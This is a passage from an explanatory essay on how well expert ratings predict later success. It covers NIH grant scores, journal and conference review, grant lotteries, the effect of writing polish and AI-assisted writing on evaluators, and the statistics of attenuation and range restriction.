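*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* makes the sceptical case with far more data. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall analysed only the 102,740 grants from Li and Agha's study with percentiles of 20 or better. They did so because the NIH now seldom funds applications that score worse than the 20th percentile, and some of its institutes stop at around the 10th, so the committees' main task is to choose among applications that would all once have been funded.

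Within this group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Fang and colleagues also tested how well it separated grants with more citations than the median from those with fewer. Their measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half has a better percentile than one from the less-cited half. The NIH's percentiles scored 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations. Only grants with percentiles of 2 or better clearly did better than the rest.

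In a footnote to his review, Clancy says his "best guess" is that this result looks so different from Li and Agha's because Fang's team analysed raw citation counts (levels) when logarithms would have suited the data better. Suppose one pair of grants leads to 10 and 20 citations, and another pair to 1,000 and 2,000. The second gap is 100 times the first in levels, but the two gaps are equal in logs because both are doublings. A few very highly cited grants account for much of the variation in levels, and no reviewer could be expected to predict exactly how many citations those grants would get. Logs reduce their influence and can make a modest but widespread pattern easier to see.

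This is a good reason to distrust the 1% figure, but it does not affect the 0.54. Taking logs does not change which of two grants has more citations, so it cannot change how well the percentiles separate the upper half from the lower. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's approach but thinks the scores are not very informative on either analysis.

The two teams disagree more about what counts as useful than about the data. In Fang's analysis, each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point difference is therefore associated with 96 fewer citations, about a third of the average grant's total in Li and Agha's study. That difference matters to an agency funding thousands of grants, but it is little help in choosing between two applications.

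Some of the difference may also have nothing to do with the reviewers' judgement. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper have risen over the years while the NIH has become stricter, so recent grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations. They could not adjust for this, but Li and Agha did and still found a link between percentiles and citations.

### The hits that medical journals missed

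In the best-known finding against peer review, Siler, Lee and Bero found that three leading medical journals had rejected the 14 submissions that later became the most cited. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62 of the 1,008 manuscripts in the study, and 757 of the rejected ones were later published elsewhere.

If the journals had picked their 62 papers at random from all those that were eventually published, they would have missed the whole top 14 about one time in three. Missing all 14 was disappointing for journals that aim to publish the most important medical research, but it does not show that they did worse than chance. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* reports that editors rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them to outside referees, so the referees were not mainly to blame. Some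 of these papers may have suited a specialist journal better.

The journals' decisions were much better on average. Accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones, though some of those citations may have come from being published in a famous journal. Rejected papers that editors had sent to referees did better than those they had turned down at once.

*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* partly avoids this problem by comparing papers that appeared in the same journal. Papers that another journal had previously rejected received on average only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them, so the earlier rejections carried real information. This rules out the cruder view that journal decisions are a lottery, but sceptics can accept it, since they never denied that editors can recognise weaker work.

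### The same score in different fields

Scores may also look noisier than they are because reviewers in different fields use them differently. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores and its decisions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this data to study 50,289 papers submitted for the conferences of 2021 to 2026. It sorts the papers by topic and compares those with nearly identical average scores.

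Among papers that scored about 5 out of 10, the five most favoured topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6%, and the five least favoured had 6.6%. This eightfold difference is the most extreme in the study, and chance must account for some of it, because certain topics had only about 50 papers at that score. The median difference between two topics at the same score was much smaller, about 6 percentage points for the 2026 conference. Still, a paper's topic helped predict its acceptance even after Xu and colleagues accounted for its score and year.

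The conference may still have treated everyone fairly. The senior reviewers who recommend decisions may know that people in one field give generous scores, or may have learned something from the written reviews that the scores did not reflect. The study also did not track what happened to the papers afterwards, so it cannot show whether the favoured topics deserved their advantage.

If a 5 in one field means the same as a 6 in another, a study that pools the two fields will make the scores look less predictive than they are within either one. The citation follow-up to the 2014 NeurIPS experiment pooled fields. Its scores had been adjusted for lenient reviewers, but that may not remove every difference between topics. Comparing work within a field could recover some of the lost information, but it wouldn't help if reviewers' opinions were simply random.

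### Drawing lots

If experts can reject bad proposals but cannot rank good ones, a funder might as well stop asking for rankings. In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall propose a modified lottery, in which reviewers would identify the proposals worth funding and the agency would draw winners from that pool at random. In their study of NIH percentiles, they and Bowen suggest that the pool could be the best-scoring 20% of applications.

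Part of the argument is about money and time. According to Fang and Casadevall, the NIH's review centre spent $110 million a year and used more than 24,000 scientists to review about 75,000 applications. Some scientists estimated that they spent at least half their working time seeking funding. A lottery would still require proposals and reviews, but reviewers could stop once they decided a proposal was good enough, and applicants would gain less from polishing a proposal beyond that point.

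Fang and Casadevall also think a lottery would be fairer. When an agency funds only one application in ten, a single unenthusiastic reviewer can get a good proposal rejected, and reviewers can favour a friend or a famous university through small differences in score that nobody could challenge. A random draw would prevent this favouritism. It might also help unconventional research, which Fang and Casadevall believe cautious committees tend to mark down.

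People who think ratings are mostly noise compare them to investing. Professional fund managers rarely beat the stock market for long, so many people do better by buying a little of everything through an index fund. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because share prices already reflect the judgements of many investors, which is a large part of why the market is so hard to beat. Grant proposals have no such price, so an expert who reads one carefully may still learn something nobody else has taken into account.

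The main objection to a lottery is that it discards scores that are weak but still useful across thousands of grants. The loss would probably be greatest for grants with percentiles of 2 or better, which did stand out in Fang's results. An agency could address much of this objection by funding those grants outright and holding a lottery for the rest.

The screen is a more awkward problem, because choosing the best 20% is itself ranking. A proposal just outside the top 20% would lose to one just inside it on a difference as doubtful as those the lottery is meant to remove. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that a more generous cutoff would not solve this, since its two committees would have agreed no better relative to chance if the conference had accepted 34% of papers instead of 23%. Still, a proposal just inside the cutoff would gain only a place in the draw, so a mistake there would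 matter less than if the cutoff decided who gets the money.

At least one funder, the Health Research Council of New Zealand, has awarded grants by lottery. It was already choosing its Explorer Grants this way when Fang and colleagues cited the scheme as a precedent in 2016, and they give no results from it. The example shows that a public funder can run a lottery, but not whether the research turns out better or worse than what a committee would have picked. To find out, an agency would have to award some grants by rank and others by lottery from the same pool of applications, then compare the results several years later.

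Such a trial could also help settle the wider argument about scores. Reviewers could still score every proposal in the draw, while the funder chose which ones to fund at random. Researchers could then see how well the scores predicted results across the whole pool, including proposals a committee would have rejected.

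## The case that experts reward polish

People who think experts reward polish suspect that reviewers share this bias, so adding more reviewers would not remove it. In the bus example, all three planners may have given a higher rating because the cost table looked clean.

It is hard to tell from experts' ordinary ratings whether they reward polish, because a well-written report may be rated highly for the careful work behind it. Researchers have therefore given judges the same work in two versions, one easier to read than the other, or looked at work that reads well but is known to be wrong.

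### Why easy reading can feel like quality

Psychologists call the ease with which a reader takes something in *processing fluency*. A clear sentence or a well-spaced table takes little effort to understand, which produces a mild feeling of ease. Readers seldom notice its source, so they may attribute the feeling to whatever they are judging. A claim then seems more likely to be true, or its author more capable. Checking whether a ridership forecast is sound takes hours, but a reader can tell at once whether it is easy to follow, and may judge its soundness by that instead.

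Daniel Oppenheimer tested this idea in five experiments on whether using long words makes writers sound clever, described in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). In a survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used long words for this purpose. In the first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, and others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67 and the long-worded versions −2.1.

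Replacing words by a fixed rule can make an essay clumsy, so the students may have been right to mark it down. Oppenheimer therefore tried the reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. Students rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent, at 4.80 out of 7 compared with 4.26 for the original, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Students also thought the author more intelligent when they read the simpler of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, whether or not they knew he had written it.

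In another experiment, students read the same essay in either an ordinary font or an italic font that was hard to read. Those who read the italic version rated the author's intelligence at 4.04 on average, compared with 4.50 for the others, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. Each student's instructions were in the same font as the essay, so the students had no reason to blame the author for it.

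The effect reversed when the cause of the difficulty was obvious. Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer that was running out of toner, and students who read the faded copy rated the author one point higher than students who read a normal copy did. He suggests that they noticed the bad printing, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. If planners do the same, telling them that one report had a professional designer might make them rate it too low.

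These experiments are fairly weak evidence, with between 27 and 85 participants each. The main differences in the first four all went in the direction that Oppenheimer predicted, but if wording and fonts do not matter, each had a roughly 5 to 10% probability of arising by chance, by an ordinary two-sided test. A related 2007 finding by Oppenheimer and three colleagues, that difficulty makes people reason more carefully, appears in a blogger's list, Aether Mug's *Famous Cognitive Psychology Experiments that Failed to Replicate*.

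It is also unclear how far the results apply to experts. Oppenheimer points out that specialists find their own jargon easy to read, and might assume that an author who avoids it is an outsider.

### The same papers, edited and unedited

In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) ran a stronger test on people who judge research as part of their job. They collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction. The editors had no training in economics and were told not to change the content.

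Thirty economists, all of whom had refereed for journals, then each judged ten papers, five in the original version and five after editing. Nobody saw both versions of a paper, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher for overall quality, or 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale. On average, they put their chance of accepting an unedited paper for a conference at about 59%, and editing raised this by 8.4 percentage points. Editing also raised their estimate of a paper's chance of appearing in a good journal by 4.1 points. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite research at one economics journal in which having once worked with the editor raised an author's chance of getting past the first screening by 3.7 points.

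Editing seemed to help badly written papers most. Their chance of acceptance rose by 11 points, compared with 6 points for better-written papers, but the sample was too small to establish that the two effects differ.

The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper. Conference organisers may spend no longer than that, but journal referees usually do, and a referee who has worked through the statistics can judge the paper on much more than its introduction. Two of the three authors worked for the consultancy that did the editing, so they had an interest in the result, although the team had registered its plans in advance.

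Feld and colleagues found only one earlier experiment of this kind, and it gave the opposite result. In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and academics preferred the versions that were harder to read. Feld's team used more papers, professional editors and whole papers instead of one section, which are good reasons to trust its result more. The team also suggests that attitudes may have changed since 1980, as governments and companies have come to favour plain language. If so, experts may reward whatever style their field currently admires rather than ease of reading itself.

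It is debatable whether the economists made a mistake. The research was the same in both versions, so anyone judging only the research should have given both the same score. But a clear paper is more useful to other researchers and to policymakers, and Feld and colleagues doubt that reviewers should ignore the writing. The edited versions might also have attracted more citations, because more people could follow them. Cortes and Lawrence suggested a similar explanation for why papers with more confident reviews at the NeurIPS conference tended to be cited more later. If the edited versions would have been cited more, the economists' preference was a good prediction, but the study did not follow the papers any further.

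### Consultants with a misleading case

Some business problems have a right answer, so it is possible to check whether persuasive work is also correct. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). In one part, 373 of the consultants worked on a case based on those the firm uses in job interviews. They had to advise the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the notes.

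The researchers designed the case to mislead GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available, and it reached the wrong conclusion when they gave it the instructions and materials. One group of consultants worked without AI, one used GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents about how to prompt it. All of them had reason to try hard, because their performance counted toward their annual bonuses.

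Consultants from the firm marked each recommendation as right or wrong. Two other groups of graders, consultants who had not taken part and business students, scored the reasoning from 1 to 10 for how clear, persuasive and coherent it was. Nobody told these graders the right answer.

| | Right answer | Average coherence score | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.86 | 38 minutes |
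| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.90 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 with prompting advice | 60% | 7.33 | 26 minutes |

Groups that were right less often scored higher for coherence. Consultants with GPT-4 and prompting advice were right least often, but their coherence scores were 25.1% higher than those of consultants without AI. Consultants with GPT-4 but no advice scored 17.9% higher than those without AI. The advised group also spent the least time on the case, so the advice may have made them trust the model more, but the difference in correctness between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

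Having GPT-4 also raised the coherence scores of consultants who chose the wrong brand, by about 1.8 points without the prompting advice and 1.4 points with it. Consultants without AI averaged 5.3 when they were wrong and 6.0 when they were right. A wrong recommendation written with AI would therefore have averaged about 7, a point more than a right one written without it. These figures are rough, because only about 20 of the consultants without AI got the answer wrong.

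The graders may have scored accurately, since they were asked to rate coherence and the recommendations written with AI may really have been more coherent. If asked which advice they would follow, they might have gone back to the interview notes and found the problem. But many clients never see the material behind a recommendation, and a client who took coherent reasoning as a sign of a correct answer would have got the worst results from the consultants whose recommendations were most coherent.

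The experiment also used only one case of this kind, which the researchers picked because the model would fail. Models have improved a lot since 2023, and a current one might well solve it. The result still matters wherever a model makes mistakes, because the mistakes can be as well written as the correct answers. Training models on human approval may even strengthen this tendency.

The other 385 consultants worked on tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing a shoe for a neglected market and writing a press release for it. Graders scored the work done with AI 30 to 34% higher, and adjusting for spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference. Specialists in shoe design, who did not know which consultants had used AI, scored it 36 to 39% higher. The advantage shrank to 12 to 14% when designers scored only the creativity of single shoe ideas. The drop could mean that part of the larger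 gain came from presentation, but creativity is also a narrower quality than the ones the other graders scored.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues regard the agreement between business students and designers as strong evidence that AI writing did not systematically fool the graders. The agreement is some evidence of this, because a designer should notice an impractical shoe that a business student would miss. But agreement between similar methods shows reliability more than validity, as Campbell and Fiske pointed out. Both groups read the same text, and no company made the shoes or tried to sell them.

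Polish may sway graders even when they are asked to score correctness separately. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people assess anonymised chatbot answers on separate criteria. The evaluators often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency, and they relied more on how an answer was written as the tasks became denser. This resembles the halo effect in Kelley and Krey's data on schoolchildren.

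### Good writing as a fair clue

People who trust expert ratings can reply that fluency is often a useful clue. The psychologist Christian Unkelbach has argued that people learn from experience what a feeling of ease means. On this view, an experienced planner trusts clear reports because they have usually proved sound, and would stop trusting them if they kept turning out to be wrong. This trust is reasonable as long as clear reports are still usually sound.

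There are good reasons to expect polished work to be better in substance. People who understand a problem can usually explain it more clearly than people who don't, and someone who lays out a cost table carefully has probably also looked at the costs. A planner with an afternoon to compare two long reports can't check everything, so it makes sense to use any clue that is right more often than not.

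Oppenheimer cites a 1999 study by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words in their assignments also had better exam grades. Yet his own participants thought writers were less intelligent when their texts had more long words. The explanation may be that able students use long words where they need them, while he added long words where they weren't needed. Readers may still learn from experience to treat every long word as a bad sign, and they would then often underrate good students.

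In 1973, the economist Michael Spence argued that such signals distinguish able people from others only if they are easier for able people to produce. AI writing tools make good writing easier for everyone, so it should become a less informative signal. Evidence from hiring and from science bears on whether it has.

### After AI made polish cheap

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. Their data covered 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to score the proposals, mainly on how well applicants had tailored them to the job. High-scoring proposals showed that the applicant had read the job description and understood what the employer wanted.

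Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring raised the applicant's chance of being hired about as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because the same freelancer wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer on them, and freelancers who sent more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

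By 2024 the premium had fallen to between $11 and $15, and tailoring no longer predicted five-star ratings at all. The later sample was smaller, with 1,659 hired freelancers, but large enough to rule out a relation as strong as the earlier one. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time. Employers had partly adjusted to the change, but they were still paying extra for tailoring.

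Tailoring differs somewhat from polish because, before AI, a freelancer had to read the job description to tailor an application. Galdin and Silbert also measured more general qualities, including clear English, a professional tone, and mentions of relevant skills and experience. Even before ChatGPT, employers paid no significant premium for these. This is evidence against the idea that surface polish easily impresses buyers, at least when they are spending their own money and can compare a dozen applicants.

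Galdin and Silbert estimated the harm from losing the signal by simulating a market in which employers could learn nothing from written proposals. The most able fifth of freelancers got 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14% more. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so these figures do not measure what has happened on the website since.

In science, the link between complex writing and acceptance seems to reverse when papers are written with AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before publication. They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify papers that had probably been written with AI, and the length of words and sentences to measure how complex, or hard to read, the writing was. Papers with more complex writing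 were more likely to get into a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference in 2024 followed the same pattern.

The result for papers written without AI doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which readers preferred simpler writing. Oppenheimer and Feld's team changed the wording of the same text, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues compared different papers. Difficult research may need long words, and a paper can deserve publication despite its prose.

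Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI writing often disguises weak research. If so, it did not fool the reviewers, who marked down the AI-assisted papers with the most complex prose. They may have seen that the research was weak, or they may have recognised a chatbot's style and disliked it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it measures a paper's quality by the reviewers' own verdict. Citations or replication attempts would be better measures of quality.

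The findings also depend on detecting AI use from abstracts, which misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text, and on comparing researchers who chose to use AI with those who did not. The data end in June 2024, before much stronger models arrived.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, avoided some of these problems with experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches both with and without ChatGPT. More than 1,100 people took part, according to Columbia Business School. Employers and investors judged the writers' expertise from the pitches, and the researchers checked these judgements against the writers' real backgrounds. ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4 to 9%. Evaluators also became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as background checks.

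To explain when AI makes judging harder, Cowgill and colleagues treat the quality of a pitch as a sum of four parts:

pitch quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

If AI improved everyone's pitches equally, evaluators could simply raise their standards. If the boost varies for reasons unrelated to expertise, the quality of a pitch becomes a less reliable sign of expertise. If novices gain more than experts, the two groups' pitches usually become harder to tell apart. This seems to have happened in the experiments on average, although the size of the boost was only weakly related to expertise. But if experts gain much more than novices, the difference in quality grows and evaluators make fewer mistakes.

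Evaluators did judge more accurately when writers from non-English-speaking countries used ChatGPT, because it helped the experts among them more than the novices. Perhaps the experts' English had made them seem less knowledgeable than they were. If so, ChatGPT removed a misleading clue, and a panel comparing reports by native and non-native speakers might also judge the substance better once software has made the quality of the language similar.

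Studies of cover letters disagree about whether AI polish still helps applicants with employers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to Freelancer.com's AI tool made letters more tailored and increased callbacks, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also reports the largest improvements among weaker applicants, but no increase in interview invitations. AI had mostly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

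As writing becomes a poorer clue to quality, Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. Blind reviewers can't use either. The planners could still add up the figures in the cost table and ask another city how its minibuses had done, but that would take much longer than noticing that a report is easy to read.

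## How far the correlations can be trusted

The correlation between expert ratings and later results depends on more than the experts' skill. It will be too weak if a study measures ratings or results poorly or follows only highly rated work, and too strong if a high rating itself helps the work succeed. Researchers can correct for some of these distortions, but only by making assumptions that are hard to check.

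### Noise in ratings and outcomes

Suppose a researcher collects several hundred consultants' reports on bus routes, the planners' ratings of each report, and the ridership a year after each city followed the advice. A different panel would have given somewhat different ratings, and roadworks or a wet winter can change a year's ridership. Random errors like these weaken a correlation, an effect statisticians call attenuation:

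r = ρ × √(a × b)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ (rho) is the true correlation, which error-free measurements would show. The reliability of the ratings is a, and the reliability of the outcome is b. If the true correlation is 0.60 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.60 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30. The ratings will seem to explain 9% of the variation in ridership instead of 36%.

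The formula also implies that if ratings have a reliability of 0.34, no other measure can be expected to correlate with them at more than √0.34, or about 0.58. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes the similar point, about using AI to score proposals, that low agreement among reviewers limits how closely any other measure can match their ratings.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging several raters' scores improves reliability:

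aₙ = n × a₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × a₁)

In this formula, a₁ is the reliability of one rater's score, n is the number of raters, and aₙ is the reliability of their average. If one planner's rating has a reliability of 0.25, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75 / 1.5, or 0.5, as in the example. The average of twelve would reach 0.8.

Both formulas assume that errors are random and independent, so a shared taste for clean tables counts as part of the true score. The "true" correlation is therefore the one a very large panel of similar planners would achieve, with any shared bias still in their ratings.

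The right correction also depends on who is using the correlation. A psychologist studying expertise may want the full 0.60, which corrects for noise in both the ratings and the outcome. A city relies on one panel, including that panel's errors, so it should correct only for noise in the outcome. For a panel of three, that gives 0.60 × √0.5, or about 0.42.

### Following only the winners

Range restriction weakens the correlation further. If cities act only on highly rated reports, the correlation among those reports is:

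r′ = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation across all the reports, r′ is the correlation among the selected ones, and u is the standard deviation of the ratings among the selected reports divided by that among all reports. If ratings follow a normal distribution and cities act on the top 20%, u is about 0.47. The observed correlation of 0.30 then falls to about 0.15, and the ratings seem to explain only 2% of the variation.

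The table shows how the example changes with the number of planners, with the true correlation at 0.60 throughout.

| Planners per report | Reliability of their average rating | Correlation across all reports | Correlation in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

We therefore can't tell from a correlation of 0.10 to 0.15 among highly rated work whether the raters have considerable skill or very little. A weak true correlation, measured accurately, would give the same figure.

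The figure of 0.47 assumes that ratings are normally distributed. The formula assumes a straight-line relation between ratings and results, with results equally scattered around the line at every rating. It also assumes that cities chose reports by rating alone, and it no longer holds exactly if they also considered price or the firm's reputation.

Grants show how much these assumptions matter. In the analysis by Fang and colleagues, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations among grants in the top fifth, a correlation of about 0.1. If the underlying scores were normally distributed and citations rose linearly with them, the correlation across all applications would be about 0.21. But if citations fell by the same amount with every percentile point from 0 to 100, it would be about 0.45, because the top fifth covers only a fifth of that scale. Data on funded grants are not enough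 to determine which figure is closer. Both may be too high, because Li and Agha found the steepest relation near the top, so extending that line downward would exaggerate how badly the rejected applications would have done. The exceptions and renegotiated projects that Lindner and Nakamura described also violate the assumption that the score alone determines funding.

For the 2014 NeurIPS papers, the chairs calculated the correlation between scores and citations separately for rejected papers (0.22) and accepted ones (0.05). If the conference had accepted the top quarter by score, and the relation were the same at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. Range restriction would then explain a little under half of the gap. The rest could be due to chance, but chance would not often produce a difference that large, so there is some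 support for the sceptics' claim that reviewers judge good papers less well than weak ones.

### Agreement among good proposals

Looking only at good work also makes reviewers seem to agree less than they do. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, define the reliability of one reviewer's score as:

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In this formula, τ² is the variance in true quality between proposals, and σ² is the variance between reviewers' scores for the same proposal. Removing the weaker proposals shrinks τ² but leaves σ² much the same, so reliability falls even if each reviewer is as careful as before.

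Erosheva and colleagues tested how agreement between reviewers changes when the weakest or best applications are left out. They used two sets of scores that covered everything from the best applications to the worst: 2,076 NIH applications, and 72 applications to a biomedical programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Single reviewers had a reliability of 0.34 at the NIH and 0.37 at the institute, and the average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.61 and 0.64. The researchers then ranked the applications by average score and dropped the weakest step by step. Estimated agreement fell to zero in both sets once they kept fewer than about 70% of the applications. When they dropped the best applications instead, it reached zero only once they kept fewer than about 45%.

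"When Zero May Not Be Zero" argues that people should not cite Pier's study of 25 funded NIH applications as proof that peer review is arbitrary. The warning is right, but the paper's own test exaggerates the problem. It selected the top applications using the same scores whose agreement it then measured. Applications that had been lucky with their reviewers were therefore more likely to be included, which further shrank the differences between applications' average scores. In Pier's study, by contrast, new reviewers read applications that earlier committees had chosen. If those committees were about as reliable as three NIH reviewers and had picked the top 18%, the new reviewers should still have had a reliability of about 0.2. Pier's estimate was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching only 0.14. The narrow range of quality among funded applications probably explains much of the disagreement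 in that study, but perhaps not all.

Erosheva and colleagues also defend the reviewers. The NIH asks them to score each application against the whole range of possible applications, so they may concentrate on separating weak proposals from the rest. They might make finer distinctions if they compared only strong proposals directly with each other. But NIH reviewers tend to keep their initial scores when the committee discusses the better applications, and other members tend to follow those scores. The defence will remain untested until an agency tries a separate comparison of its best proposals.

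### When a high rating causes success

Ratings can also look more predictive than they are if they affect the outcome. A city may advertise a new bus service more if its expert panel rated it highly, and the extra passengers will then make the rating look more accurate than it was.

Pianists who do well in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium tend to have better careers. The judges may have recognised the best pianists, or a high rank may have brought concerts and recording contracts that a similar pianist with a lower rank did not get. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the randomly drawn order of performance to separate these explanations.

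*Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) uses data on 132 finalists from 11 piano competitions between 1952 and 1991. Each finalist had a week to learn a concerto written for the occasion, which was also new to the judges. Two pianists played each evening. Those who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to rank near the top. Ginsburgh suggests that the judges became less severe as they got used to the piece.

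An early slot in the draw is unrelated to a pianist's talent. If pianists with early slots later had weaker careers, the likely reason is that the slot lowered their rank. The economists used order of performance and gender as instruments, meaning that they predicted each finalist's rank from these two variables and then tested whether the predicted rank was related to later success.

In a simple comparison, each place higher in the ranking was associated with about 1.5 more points in later ratings by 12 music critics, on a scale from 0 to 48. Using only the differences in rank predicted by the instrumental variables, the estimated effect was about 2.4 points. This estimate is clearly above zero, but too imprecise to show that rank matters more than the simple comparison suggests. Finalists with higher predicted ranks also appeared in more record catalogues. Gender is a less convincing instrumental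 variable than the draw, because it could affect a musician's career in ways unrelated to rank.

Playing order seems to affect scores outside Belgium too. Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Does Order Distort Evaluation?*, studied Japan's largest piano competition from 2004 to 2022 and found that earlier performers consistently received lower scores. They suggest that judges avoid extreme marks until they know how good the other performers are. In a 2023 experiment, they told some judges about this bias but found no strong evidence that doing so reduced it overall.

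The Belgian judges' rankings closely matched later careers at least partly because the rankings themselves affected those careers. A researcher who knew only the rankings and the careers would therefore overestimate the judges' foresight. The judges may still have recognised talent, but we cannot tell how much from the correlation.

*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found a strong correlation between how selective a conference is and how often other researchers cite its papers. Part of this may be because a conference's prestige attracts citations, much as a high rank helps a pianist's career. Authors who expect few citations may also submit to less competitive conferences, in which case the correlation would partly reflect their own judgement.

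Reputation can have a similar effect before anyone makes a decision. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that the NIH grants with percentiles of 2 or better, the only ones that clearly stood out in Fang's analysis, may have done so because of the Matthew effect, the tendency for well-known scientists to receive more recognition than others for similar work. Li and Agha's controls for past publications and grants make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

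Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones covers a wide range of quality, but the correlation then partly reflects the effect of publication. Studying only accepted papers removes that effect but narrows the range of quality, which also distorts the correlation. Card and DellaVigna avoided much of this problem in part of their study by following only rejected papers, which still vary widely in quality because leading journals reject most submissions.

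### Corrections that go too far

A weak correlation among selected work invites researchers to correct it upwards. Hiring researchers have done this for decades, and their experience shows how the correction can go wrong. In the field's best-known summary, Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated how well 19 hiring methods predict performance on the job. Sackett and three colleagues revised many of the estimates in 2022. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new figures side by side:

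| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work-sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Tests of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Among hiring methods, the closest to rating a deliverable is a work-sample test, in which an applicant does part of the job and someone scores the result. Its estimate fell the most. Overcorrection for range restriction cannot explain the drop, because Schmidt and Hunter noted that they could not make that correction for work samples. Newer data changed some of the 2022 estimates and may explain this one.

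Cognitive ability tests are a better example of overcorrection. Some studies of these tests are predictive, meaning that applicants take the test and researchers later measure the performance of those who were hired. If the employer used the test to choose them, their scores cover a narrow range and a large correction makes sense. But about 80% of the studies are concurrent, meaning that researchers test current employees. The employer hired most of them in some other way, so their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Researchers had applied correction factors from predictive studies to both kinds.

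In the bus example, correcting a correlation of 0.15 to 0.30 is right if the 0.15 comes from only the top 20% of reports. If it comes from reports of every standard, the same correction makes the result twice what it should be.

Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction for range restriction when there is no sound basis for estimating it. According to them, Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett's team agrees, but only if the test correlates at more than 0.70 with whatever the employer originally used to choose staff and the employer hired no more than about a tenth of applicants. They find it implausible that the average study meets both conditions. Their argument seems stronger, although making no correction is itself a guess that the restriction was small.

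Newer studies suggest that the correlation for cognitive ability is lower still. Sackett and colleagues report that a 2022 analysis of 113 studies from this century found an average correlation of 0.16 before any correction and 0.23 after. Part of the decline may be due to changes in work, since the older data came largely from manufacturing and employers now give more weight to teamwork.

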